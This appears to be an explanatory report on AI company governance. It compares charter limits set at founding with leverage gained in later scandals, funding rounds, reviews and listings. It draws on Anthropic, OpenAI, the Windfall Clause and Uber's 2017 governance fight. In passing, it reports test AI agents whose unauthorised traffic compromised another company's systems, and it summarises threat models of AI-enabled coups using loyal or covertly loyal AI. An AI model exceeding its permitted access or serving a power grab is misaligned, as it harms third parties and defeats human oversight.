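# Governing AI companies: fixing the rules at founding versus using later crises as leverage over insiders

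## What leverage over AI company insiders is, and when outsiders have it

The governance of AI companies concerns who directs the firms that build advanced AI, who can remove those people, and who can change these rules. The firms that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet), xAI (now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX) and Meta. Most of the rules are ordinary corporate law, with some unusual additions that founders and their lawyers devised.

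Some people who want to restrain AI companies would write limits into a company's founding documents, while it is small and its founders have little to lose. Others expect to win more concessions later, when a scandal, lawsuit, regulatory review or need for money gives outsiders a chance to make demands.

Insiders are the founders, executives and controlling shareholders who decide what an AI company does. Outsiders are everyone else with a stake in restraining them: regulators, courts, independent trustees, investors without control, staff and the public. Leverage is the ability to make insiders accept or keep a limit on their power that they would otherwise refuse or drop. Much of the disagreement is about the difference between getting insiders to accept a limit and getting them to keep it.

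### Why control of these companies matters

The insiders are few, and some of them find this troubling. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, spoke in an interview of "a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies" and said he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with the concentration of power (Fortune, 2026). A month earlier he had named AI companies as a tier of risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his reasons: the companies control large datacenters, train the leading models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. As an insider, he was speaking against his own interest, although his statements did not reduce his powers.

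Any large undertaking has needed many people. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 workers at its peak and had to recruit them all and keep them willing. Workers can check their leaders by objecting, leaking or resigning, and a company that runs on AI workers loses that check. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways a small group could then seize power: replacing officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to one leader, building hidden loyalties into systems that others will use, or keeping the strongest capabilities in weapons design, strategy and hacking to themselves. It lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to try.

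All three routes need AI far more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published, and 80,000 Hours concedes that the future could go differently. Competition could keep several firms at similar levels, or cheaper methods could give many groups equally strong systems. There is reason to care who controls a frontier company even without these scenarios, because insiders already decide which models to release and whom to supply. But the scenarios explain why so many of the people who worry about this want limits that a determined chief executive could not lift. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority may simply remove limits that become inconvenient. Forethought grants this but replies that a single leader could not remove some limits, such as government oversight.

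### The instruments, and how each comes undone

Most of the instruments of leverage work through the company's charter, the certificate of incorporation that its organisers file with the state to create it. For Delaware companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the Delaware Code's *Formation* provisions set out the procedure. The charter fixes the share classes, the voting rights and the way to change them. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a teaching text, compares the charter to a constitution but adds that it is not a "forever" contract. To change a charter term, the board must propose an amendment and the holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must approve it. Stockholders cannot propose an amendment themselves, so whoever chooses the directors can usually block one.

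A charter can divide the stock into classes with different rights. Founders mostly use this to protect themselves, through super-voting stock, which carries a larger share of the votes than of the economic stake. At SpaceX, the shares of Musk and other insiders carry ten times the votes of ordinary ones, according to Gill Whitehead in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*. A special class can also bind insiders if an outsider holds it. A company normally needs the holders' consent to weaken the class's rights. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, a class votes separately on any amendment that would alter its powers or special rights for the worse, which protects founders and trustees alike. Without that consent, the class lasts until an expiry clause ends it. Anthropic's founders, for instance,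 will lose their special share after a transition period if fewer than three of them remain in the entity that holds it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

A trust can hold such a class on behalf of a purpose. The financially disinterested trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's board through a special share. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design as outside counsel, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Stockholders can undo a trust if its terms let them. Anthropic's wording, quoted by the blogger jeanne-s (2026), allowed changes without the trustees' consent "if sufficiently large supermajorities of the stockholders agree". Another blogger, thezvi, interprets the arrangement in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as still letting founders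 and employees together overrule the trustees after the company's listing.

A charity can also control the company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, and its foundation still has the legal power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. Insiders can undo nonprofit control by restructuring, though state attorneys general, who supervise charities, can contest this. Nonprofit control can also weaken in practice while the foundation's legal powers stay the same. Whitehead points to the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but pressure from investors and staff reversed the decision within days.

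Public benefit corporation (PBC) status is the mildest of these instruments. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Directors can meet this duty easily, because the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions accept any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the public who are supposed to benefit, and only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue over how directors balance these interests. Anthropic has said that PBC status gives its board legal latitude but was insufficient for the problems it foresaw, so it added the trust. A company can drop PBC status through an ordinary charter amendment. Under the Delaware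 Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), a company needed the votes of two-thirds of its stock to become a PBC, but the current provisions require no special vote to adopt or drop the status.

Contracts bind insiders to a particular party, such as an investor, a cloud supplier or a government customer. That party can waive its rights or trade them for something it wants more, and a company may decide that breaking the contract would cost less than honoring it.

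Statutes bind insiders whether they agree or not, and it takes a legislature to undo them. Legislatures sometimes change them, as Delaware did in 2023 when it lowered the vote companies need to increase their authorised shares, a change Delaware Courts described in an opinion about the charter of Tilray, Inc. A company can also move to another state. Whitehead notes that Musk moved SpaceX to Texas after a Delaware court voided his Tesla pay package, in a ruling that a later decision overturned.

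All of these need somebody to invoke them. An outside enforcer, such as an attorney general, is someone insiders do not control who can compel compliance with a rule. Nonprofit control comes with an outside enforcer. PBC status hardly does, because only shareholders can sue, and jeanne-s says they have strong financial reasons not to.

### From incorporation to listing

Outsiders have no say on the day a company is incorporated. Until the company has received payment for stock, a majority of its directors (or of its incorporators, if it has no directors yet) can rewrite the whole charter by filing a new certificate, so founders who give up power at this stage can take it back the next day.

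After the first investment, amendments also need the stockholders' approval. The founding stage runs from incorporation to the first large funding rounds, when the company is worth little and founders and early investors write the first control terms. Later moments are the occasions after that stage when people can reopen those terms.

Funding rounds reopen company charters because new investors usually want a new class of stock, and the company must amend its charter if the charter does not already authorise one. The board proposes the amendment, a majority of the stock approves it, and any existing class it would harm also votes separately. Existing investors therefore have a say, and new investors can make their money conditional on other changes to the charter at the same time.

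A scandal, a safety incident, a lawsuit or a regulatory review reopens a company's rules only if someone uses it to press for changes. A sale, by contrast, can transfer the business to an owner that the charter doesn't bind. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, a company can sell substantially all its assets with a board resolution and the approval of a majority of the stock. Drafters who protect a charter term against amendment therefore have to protect it against a sale as well.

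A stock market listing is the last of these moments that insiders schedule. They settle the control terms with their bankers and large investors beforehand, and afterwards the public shareholders are numerous and scattered. SpaceX's listing in June 2026 raised $75 billion and Anthropic's in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nasdaq now admits very large newcomers to its main index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Whitehead argues that this weakens buyers further, because index funds must buy almost at once, so fund managers who might have held out for better terms have less to bargain with. Anthropic's founders held 50.1% of the general vote after the listing, as Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) had proposed.

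Listing does make one rule more favourable to outsiders. Stockholders who want to sue a private PBC over its balancing duty must together own at least 2% of its shares. Once the company lists, they need only $2 million worth of shares if that is less than 2%. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put Anthropic's value at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, and 2% of that is $22 billion. Listing therefore cut the required stake by a factor of about eleven thousand, though the suit itself remains very hard to win.

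### A simple model of when insiders accept a limit

The model below is this report's own simplification, and the numbers in it are invented. Insiders accept a constraint when

W + P ≥ C

W is what insiders gain by accepting the constraint, namely donations, a good reputation and recruits who care about the mission. P is the loss outsiders can credibly impose on them for refusing, such as a blocked restructuring, a lost funding round or a walkout. C is what insiders expect to lose by living under the constraint.

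| Moment | W | P | C | W + P | What insiders do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Accept |
| Some years later | 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 5.5 | Refuse |
| Scandal | 0.5 | 9 | 8 | 9.5 | Accept |
| Scandal fades | 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 3.5 | Repeal, if they can |

C can rise from 1 to 8 while the wording of the rule stays the same. Suppose the rule would cost insiders 8 if the company became hugely valuable and nothing if it failed, and the founders put the chance of success at one in eight. The expected cost at founding is then 1. P is zero at that point because a regulator can take very little from a dozen people with no product. By the second row, the company has plenty to lose and P is 5.5, but C has risen to 8.

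Outsiders do not all push the same way. In the model, investors who dislike a constraint raise C. When OpenAI still capped its investors' returns, SoftBank offered it $30 billion and, according to jeanne-s, threatened to cut the sum to $20 billion unless OpenAI removed the caps. Keeping the caps would have cost OpenAI $10 billion on top of whatever they already cost it.

In the last row, after the scandal, insiders live under a rule they would no longer accept, so they will drop it if they are free to. The same is true of a rule adopted at founding. By the second row, W + P has risen from 2 to 5.5, but insiders now lose 8 under the rule, so they would want to drop it too, even if they signed it gladly. A rule survives such a period only if repealing it requires the consent of someone who would refuse.

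Whoever is meant to block the repeal of a rule must have both the legal right to do so and the will to use it. A director whom the founders appoint lacks that will, and investors who would profit from the repeal may lack it too. Supermajority requirements are also weaker than they look. Under Delaware law, a charter provision that requires a higher vote can be repealed only by that same higher vote. But if repealing a rule takes two-thirds of a company's votes and the founders hold 50.1%, they need only another 16.6 points, about a third of the 49.9 points that others hold. Blocking the repeal would therefore take about two-thirds of the other holders' votes.

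The two tests also conflict. Insiders lose less from a rule they expect to shed in a few years than from one they expect to keep, so they accept the temporary rule more readily. With W + P at 5.5, they refuse a lasting constraint that would lose them 8 but agree to a temporary one that would lose them 4. If insiders concede a rule easily, at founding or later, that is some evidence that they don't expect it to last.

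The model treats insiders as a single actor who measures money, power and reputation on one scale. This is inaccurate, but the model is good enough to describe what the two sides claim.

Advocates of fixing governance at founding claim that C is lowest and W highest then, so founders will agree to a lot without being threatened. They also claim that founders can give someone independent the power to refuse at founding, and that the rule will then survive if the founders change their minds. Waiting means relying on P to exceed C, even though C grows with the company.

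Advocates of using later leverage argue that when P is zero, founders accept only the constraints they are happy with. They also argue that the people who must consent to repealing an early rule tend to be investors or allies, who will agree when asked. On this view, insiders accept constraints they would otherwise refuse when P exceeds C, and the state can supply both the threat and an enforcer who has no reason to agree to repeal.

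When to intervene is an open question even among people who think the danger is severe. *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the 80,000 Hours profile, expresses uncertainty about whether it is better to step in late, when events look like a power grab, or early, when they look more like a gradual erosion of checks. In the model, the answer depends on how often P exceeds C before a company is too strong to threaten, and on who has the power to refuse when insiders ask to reverse their concession.

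## The case for fixing governance at founding

Advocates of early rules argue that outsiders should ask for limits while the company is still likely to fail, because insiders then give up the least by agreeing and regard it as a small favour.

Founders also have their own reasons to agree. People who start AI laboratories have often feared what such a laboratory could become. In a 2017 email, which the political economist Andrew Hall quotes in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), two of OpenAI's founders objected to terms that would have let Elon Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Founders need recruits too. Startups usually pay below-market salaries and make up the difference in shares, as the legal scholar Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. A new laboratory can also offer a binding promise about how it will use its technology to researchers who worry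 about that. A few years later, those researchers own shares that such a promise might make less valuable. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, TIME reported, staff with valuable equity joined the investors in pressing for his return.

At founding, few people have to agree on a company's rules. Each later funding round adds shareholders who may have to consent to a change. If the company adopts a rule that limits profit, existing shareholders stand to lose money. Investors who arrive after the rule lose much less, because they can pay less for their shares. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel made this point in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991) with the example of a company formed to publish a newspaper first and make a profit second. The first investors consented to those priorities, and later ones bought at a price that reflected them, so neither group has grounds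 to complain.

Managers are another obstacle to changing the rules at an established company. A contributor to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), Columbia Law School's site on corporate law, writes that the hardest part of putting substantive policies into corporate charters is convincing managers to accept terms that could expose them to lawsuits. Founders are freer to experiment, although venture capitalists advise them against it. According to TIME, Anthropic's founders went against that advice in 2021 because they thought powerful AI would need new forms of governance.

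### What an early promise costs: the Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) quantifies the claim that early promises cost companies little. It proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits they could earn only through an economically transformative breakthrough. The rate rises in steps, like an income tax, as the company's profits grow as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy.

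Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Slice of profit, as a share of world product | Size of slice | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% (the company stops at 1.87%) | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

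The company would give away just under a tenth of its profit each year. A 50% rate applies to profits above 10% of world product, which this company does not reach.

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated what the promise would cost a company that signed in 2019. They assumed that the company would owe $488.12 billion every year forever once it succeeded, and discounted the payments at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software companies, to get $64.934 billion. The usual method gives a larger figure. At 10%, a perpetual payment of $488.12 billion a year is worth $4,881 billion when it begins, and dividing that by 1.1 for each of the 41 years between 2019 and 2060 leaves about $98 billion. Multiplying by 0.9 forty-one times instead gives the published figure exactly. O'Keefe and colleagues do not explain their method, but they probably did this, which makes their estimate about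 a third too low.

Either way, the company owes nothing if it fails, so the expected cost depends on its chance of success.

| Chance of success | Expected cost, from the published figure | Expected cost, from the standard perpetuity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.65 billion | $0.98 billion |
| 10% | $6.5 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 50% | $32.5 billion | $49 billion |

O'Keefe and colleagues compared their 1% figure, $649 million, with the $414 million in cash that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. They concluded that the promise would cost only about 60% more than leading corporate philanthropy. On the standard calculation it would cost well over twice as much, which a large company could still afford.

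Delay matters even more than probability here. If the same payments were ten years away instead of 41, they would be worth about $1.9 trillion today, and a 10% chance of owing them would cost $188 billion. That is about 190 times the cost of a 1% chance 41 years out, so few boards would sign the promise then, even with identical wording.

The small chance that the company succeeds reduces both what a promise costs the founders and what it is worth to the public by the same proportion. But the public has reason to discount the future less steeply than a software company's investors do. At 3% a year, the perpetuity that costs the company $98 billion is worth about $4.8 trillion. Founders can therefore sell the promise for much less than it is worth to the people who would benefit, which is the best economic argument for asking early.

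The law also favours signing early. Directors must act in the company's interests, but courts give them wide latitude on donations and judge their decisions by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Windfall Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, a year in which investors had valued the company at $100 million. Those options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. A payment of that size would look absurd, but the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them. By the same logic, directors give away little if they sign the clause while a windfall is remote, but have much more to justify if they wait until one is likely.

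The clause governs only what happens to the money and leaves the founders in charge of everything else, including which systems to build. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that it takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would escape it through loopholes, creative accounting or refusal to pay. They think careful drafting could prevent some of this, but concede that the clause probably cannot deal with a company that intentionally flouts its commitments.

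### Whether companies would keep the promise

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether companies would want to back out once they knew who was winning. They used an existing model of an AI race. Each company has a capability, which sets how fast it can go, and chooses a level of safety. More safety makes it slower. The fastest company wins, and its level of safety is the probability that the world avoids a disaster in which everyone gets nothing.

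How much safety the winner gives up depends on its lead and on enmity, the model's measure of how bad a rival's victory is for a company. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. When the companies know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

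A Windfall Clause makes losing less painful, because whoever wins has to donate part of the prize. That lowers the effective enmity, which lets the leader be safer. The drawback is that companies value donated money less than money they keep. The table below applies the paper's formulas to two companies that value it 30% less. An outright win without a disaster is worth 1.

| Leader's lead | Share pledged | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
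|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | None | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the close race, a leader that signed a full pledge early would like to cut it to 68%, the smallest pledge that removes all risk of disaster. But it would rather keep the full pledge than have none, because without the clause the companies would go back to cutting safety and the leader's payoff would fall from 0.70 to 0.40. Bova and colleagues conclude that early pledges are credible because companies have little reason to abandon the clause as they learn more.

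That conclusion depends on the race staying close. A leader that is 0.5 ahead can be perfectly safe without any clause, and it gains by leaving. In the paper's standard case of two companies, chance alone gives the leader a lead of that size 56% of the time, compared with about 6% when there are ten companies. The promise is therefore most likely to be broken when one company is far ahead, which is also when the public would most want it kept. Bova and colleagues also assume that the clause binds only if every competitor signs, and note an earlier worry that a company with a windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

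They found that companies can often agree on a clause more easily once capabilities are known than earlier, because they can fit the pledge to the actual danger. They still advise against waiting, since it takes time to persuade every competitor and safety research should start as early as possible.

### Rules before power, and before panic

Hall studies how constitutions restrain rulers and has helped Meta design oversight of its content decisions. In Free Systems, he argues that limits on an AI company have to exist before it gains a decisive lead. Customers, courts and regulators can punish a drug company that misbehaves. But an AI company with such a lead might outthink its regulators, outmanoeuvre its competitors and shape public opinion, and then none of these checks would work.

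Hall also argues that a real limit needs an outside enforcer. He admires the content of the document Anthropic calls a constitution for its AI model, Claude, but Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at will. He compares this to the rule of Frederick the Great, the Prussian king whose tolerant policies had no structure to preserve them after his death. As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members with a contractual right to see safety evaluations and internal deliberations. Its members, or employees by petition, could delay any release by 90 days while independent reviewers examined it.

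Hall's argument requires a company to fix its rules before its systems become powerful enough to put it beyond its opponents' reach, which it could do at founding or later. His main historical example, the English settlement of 1688–89, better supports using later crises as leverage. After the settlement, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change taxes or the terms of its loans. Parliament won that power from a centuries-old monarchy after decades of fiscal and constitutional crisis. The example supports fixing rules at founding only if an AI company might pass beyond its opponents' reach faster than the English Crown did. Hall believes this, and much of his case depends on it.

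A related argument is that people should write the rules before they are under pressure. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall to a level fixed in advance. Exchanges set that level in calm conditions so that nobody has to decide during a panic whether to stop. The paper proposes that AI laboratories similarly publish in advance which checks they must complete before taking the next consequential step with a new system. Otherwise a laboratory under competitive pressure will decide what counts as enough checking when it already wants to move on.

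Without a rule written in advance, people can be slow to recognise a problem. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents that the company was testing. They understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, by which time the agents had compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A rule could have required a halt until someone explained the traffic.

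But calm periods also occur after founding. American stock exchanges were already old institutions when they adopted trading halts, after the crash of October 1987 had shown them what could go wrong. Advocates of founding rules also have to argue that AI companies will have few calm periods later, because each funding round increases the pressure to move fast.

### Why a first charter differs from an amendment

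*Limiting Contractual Freedom in Corporate Law* (1989), by Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School, gives a separate reason to trust a company's original terms more than later changes. When founders first sell shares to the public, a term that would hurt the buyers lowers the price, so the founders bear the cost. But an amendment comes after the shareholders have paid. A single vote will almost never decide the outcome, so each small shareholder has little reason to study the proposal, and a majority can approve a change that makes their own shares less valuable. Bebchuk concluded that the law could leave founders wide freedom over the first charter and still restrict how companies amend it.

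*Amending Corporate Charters and Bylaws* (2017), a paper summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds a comparison with ordinary contracts. Someone who dislikes a proposed change to a contract can refuse it or end the relationship, and the other party then loses the benefit of the deal. An unhappy shareholder can only sell, which does the company no direct harm. The paper therefore calls for more vigilance about amendments, especially when directors change bylaws without asking shareholders.

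If this is right, a limit in an AI company's first charter deserves more protection than a simple majority vote provides, and companies should have to justify removing it. But Bebchuk was concerned with shareholders whom managers might exploit. When an AI company drops a safety limit, its shareholders may well gain, while the people who lose have no shares or votes. The pricing argument doesn't protect them, so a founding charter has to give someone else the power to block such changes on their behalf.

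### Founders may write the rules for themselves

Bebchuk's reasoning also protects terms that founders write in their own favour. Kahan, in *Corporate constitutionalism*, notes that Delaware law allows a company to entrench many different structures. Founders who can bind themselves can also give themselves ten votes a share, and at founding no regulator or public campaign stops them. Adopting a public purpose does not prevent this. Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, similar to a Delaware PBC, according to Weiss, and Musk firmly controlled it.

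Advocates can answer that founders will be able to entrench themselves whether or not anyone asks them for limits, so not asking doesn't prevent it. Founders can also entrench themselves later. Anthropic's founders secured a majority of the general vote through the terms of its stock market listing, five years after they started the company.

This answer leaves a selection problem. Companies adopt limits at founding because the founders want them, or because donors, early investors or senior recruits whom the founders need insist on them. A founder who wants unchecked control will choose different backers. Founding rules may therefore bind the more cautious laboratories and miss the ones that most need them. Hall suggests that a company could make its commitments conditional on rivals accepting equivalent ones, as states do in arms control, and that the first company with credible outside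 oversight would make it embarrassing for others to refuse it. Both mechanisms work on established companies, so they are better suited to a later stage than to founding.

### Nobody knows yet what needs governing

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and change is slow and expensive. Advocates of founding rules rely on the difficulty of changing course later, but the difficulty of foreseeing harm counts against them. When OpenAI's founders set up their charity in 2015, they could hardly have drafted a rule about swarms of AI agents escaping from a test and attacking another company.

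The usual reply is that founders should decide who can intervene and leave open the grounds for intervening. A charter can let an independent body stop a release without listing the dangers that might justify it. If a rule needs a number, the drafters can choose one that adjusts automatically. O'Keefe and colleagues tied their brackets to world product so that the clause would respond to a company's share of the economy, whatever the economy's size. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have an independent body define what counts as a completed review, with any change to the rules published.

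This reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a rule fixed in advance only moves discretion to whoever defines the trigger and checks whether it has occurred. If founders leave the substance open, they are relying on the judgement of people they may never meet, who will face problems nobody has described to them. The dilemma is therefore a strong reason against setting detailed rules early, but a much weaker one against an early grant of the power to refuse.

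### Formal control and actual power

Weiss doubts that a formal power to refuse is worth much. He studies structures that give control of an AI startup to people without a financial stake, as OpenAI's charity and Anthropic's trust do, and argues that control over what a company needs can outweigh control over its board. Venture capitalists can withhold the next stage of funding, large technology companies supply computing power, and a celebrated chief executive can threaten to leave and take the staff along. OpenAI's board faced several of these pressures when it dismissed Altman.

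Weiss shows with an example that even a perfectly public-spirited controller will sometimes give in to an investor. Suppose a startup is short of money, and a safety feature would raise the social value of its product by 10. Its only investor threatens to cut off funding unless the company releases the product immediately without the feature. If the product is worth 5 to society without the feature, the controller will release it, because 5 is better than the zero from closing down. Without the threat, society would have got 15. If the product is worth −5 without the feature, the controller will let the company close, and society loses the 5 it would have gained from the finished version. The threat changes the outcome unless the product would be harmful even with the feature.

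He adds that outsiders may judge risks badly, even with good intentions. Founders usually understand their technology better than any trustee does, especially in the early stages, when outsiders have little to inspect.

These are serious objections to relying on a board seat alone, but they do not make formal rights useless. Weiss himself calls the allocation of formal control an important part of any startup's design. In his example, the controller gives in because the company has a single funder and no reserves. A controller with enough money to finish the safety feature could ignore the threat. Founders can prepare by relying on several investors and suppliers, and by giving trustees powers they can use without destroying the company. Dismissing a chief executive puts the whole company at risk, whereas investors would lose far less by accepting the 90-day delay that Hall proposes. Trustees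 with a right to information would also depend less on the founders' account of the risks.

Weiss also objects that unusual structures may put off investors and employees, which conflicts with Hall's hope that credible limits will attract the best researchers. Weiss cites a study that counted only 707 investments in PBCs between 2013 and 2019, against about 50,000 venture capital investments overall. The count cannot settle the matter because it does not show how many founders wanted such a structure but failed to find money for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised billions with unusual structures in place, but Weiss regards them as elite exceptions with rare bargaining power. His objection is therefore a much stronger argument against requiring every AI startup to adopt such rules than against asking this of the few laboratories that could afford to train the most powerful systems.

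## The case that later moments give more leverage

Rules set at founding do not constrain founders who want no limits. Advocates of later leverage hope to constrain those founders too, because after a few years insiders depend on investment, licences, skilled staff and public trust, all of which other people can withhold.

Outsiders also know more by then. Hardly anyone watches a new company, but after a few years outsiders can learn from its accounts, customers, former employees and sometimes victims. They also get more than one attempt. A company is founded only once but may raise money ten times, so people who fail to win a limit in one round can ask again in the next.

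### Four kinds of later moment

A scandal makes people willing to use the legal rights they already have, though it gives them no new ones. Large shareholders reconsider their votes, engineers listen to offers from competitors, and prosecutors and plaintiffs open cases. Insiders face no fixed deadline, but they lose staff and customers the longer the scandal lasts, so they want to settle. Information comes out through leaks, lawsuits and the inquiries that companies commission to show good faith. An accident can also reveal a danger that outsiders had only guessed at, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Outsiders can then demand that an executive leave, that independent directors join the board, or that an auditor inspect the company, although insiders who control enough votes can still refuse and wait.

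In a regulatory review, an official who owns no shares in the company can refuse permission. The company faces a deadline, the day a licence expires or a transaction has to close. Officials can often require documents that the company would never show the public, and they can attach conditions to their approval that a court will enforce. State attorneys general were in this position when OpenAI wanted to restructure. This power covers only steps that need permission, so it doesn't reach a company that never merges, restructures or applies for a licence.

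In a funding round, new investors can refuse to pay unless they get board seats or different voting rights, and existing shareholders can refuse to approve the charter amendment that the round requires. Insiders have to close the round before the company runs out of cash or the investors take their money elsewhere. Investors inspect accounts, contracts and legal risks before they pay, but they usually keep what they find confidential.

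A stock market listing makes much more information public. In the United States, a company has to file a prospectus that discloses its audited accounts, its dealings with insiders and who holds the votes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, can hold up the sale until the disclosure is adequate, but it doesn't judge whether the voting structure is fair. Fund managers make that judgment, and they can offer less or decline to buy. The company is under pressure to list soon because employees and early investors want to sell their shares and the market could fall first.

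Fund managers can ask for one vote per share, or for an expiry date on founders' extra votes, with mixed results. Among companies that listed in 2019, Zoom agreed that its super-voting shares would expire after 15 years at the latest, according to Intelligize's *Uber Goes Conventional with IPO Share Structure*. At Pinterest, holders would lose their extra votes after seven years only if they had sold more than half of their super-voting shares. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large funds, objected that this was not the expiry it had requested. Lyft's co-founders held all of its 20-vote shares when it listed in spring 2019, according to Quartz's *Uber is bucking the biggest trend in startup IPOs this decade*.

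When these moments overlap, the threats add up. On the invented scale used earlier, suppose insiders would lose 8 by accepting a limit and gain 0.5 in goodwill. A scandal threatens them with a loss of 4, and a stalled funding round with another 4. They would refuse the limit if they faced only one of these threats, since avoiding that loss and gaining the goodwill would be worth 4.5, but they would accept it if they faced both, since the total would be 8.5.

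### How Uber's founder lost his extra votes

Several of these moments coincided at Uber in 2017. Its co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, owned about 10% of the stock but held about 16% of the votes, because early holders' shares carried ten votes each. He also had unusual influence over the board. In May 2016, an Uber officer asked directors and major investors to approve a new charter and voting agreement that would add three board seats for Kalanick to fill.

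In its *Verified Complaint* (2017), the venture capital firm Benchmark accused Kalanick of hiding misconduct from investors when he asked for the seats. Benchmark said it held about 20% of the votes, signed about nine days after the request, and believed the change would have failed without its support. On this account, Benchmark could have blocked the change in 2016 but lacked the information that would have led it to do so.

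That information came out in 2017. In February, Waymo, Google's former self-driving car division, sued Uber over stolen trade secrets. Court filings showed that Uber had hired forensic investigators in 2016 to check whether engineers at a startup it was buying had kept Waymo's files. Complaints of sexual harassment led to an inquiry by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general. Fortune (2017) reported that in June the Benchmark partner Bill Gurley gathered four other large shareholders to push Kalanick out as chief executive.

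Kalanick resigned but kept his votes and his control of three board seats. On 20 June he signed a letter promising to fill two of those seats with independent people approved by nearly all the other directors. According to Benchmark, he then took the remaining seat himself and refused to write the promise into the voting agreement. Benchmark sued on 10 August. Kalanick replied that the lawsuit rested on "a fabrication" (Fortune, 2017), and in September he filled the other two seats without consulting the board.

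Kalanick gave up his extra votes at Uber only when a large investment from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, depended on it. On 3 October 2017, all 11 directors, including Kalanick, voted for one vote per share and a larger board. The Los Angeles Times (2017) described the vote as an attempt to end the infighting and secure SoftBank's money. Fortune (2017) reported that the reforms would take effect only if the investment closed, and that SoftBank threatened to invest in Lyft instead if the deal fell through.

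The deal closed on 18 January 2018. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber completes sale of $9.3 billion in stock to SoftBank-led group* (2018) confirmed that it ended the super-voting rights. About $8 billion of the total went to existing shareholders, who sold at a $48 billion valuation, 30% below the previous one. Kalanick and Benchmark were both among the sellers, as Uber (2019) disclosed when it listed. Many of the people who had to agree to the reforms therefore had a personal reason to let the deal go ahead.

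| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Votes per early holder's share | 10 | 1 |
| Kalanick's share of the votes | 16% | 11% |
| Seats on the board | 11 | 17 |
| Kalanick's three seats, as a share of the board | 27% | 18% |

Kalanick won concessions in return. BuzzFeed News' *Uber Searches For Harmony After Board Limits The Power Of Its Former CEO* reported that he persuaded the board to drop a plan that would have made it harder for him in particular to come back as chief executive. He also kept the right to fill his three seats, and Benchmark agreed to drop its lawsuit, so no court decided whether its allegations were true.

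The reform lasted at least until Uber's listing in May 2019. Uber advertised its single class of votes to investors, and the agreement that reserved board seats for particular shareholders ended at the listing. But Uber is weak evidence about founders who hold a majority. Kalanick had 16% of the votes, so the other shareholders could outvote him once they agreed. No coalition of shareholders could outvote Anthropic's founders, who hold a majority of the general vote.

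### Why new rules tend to follow crises

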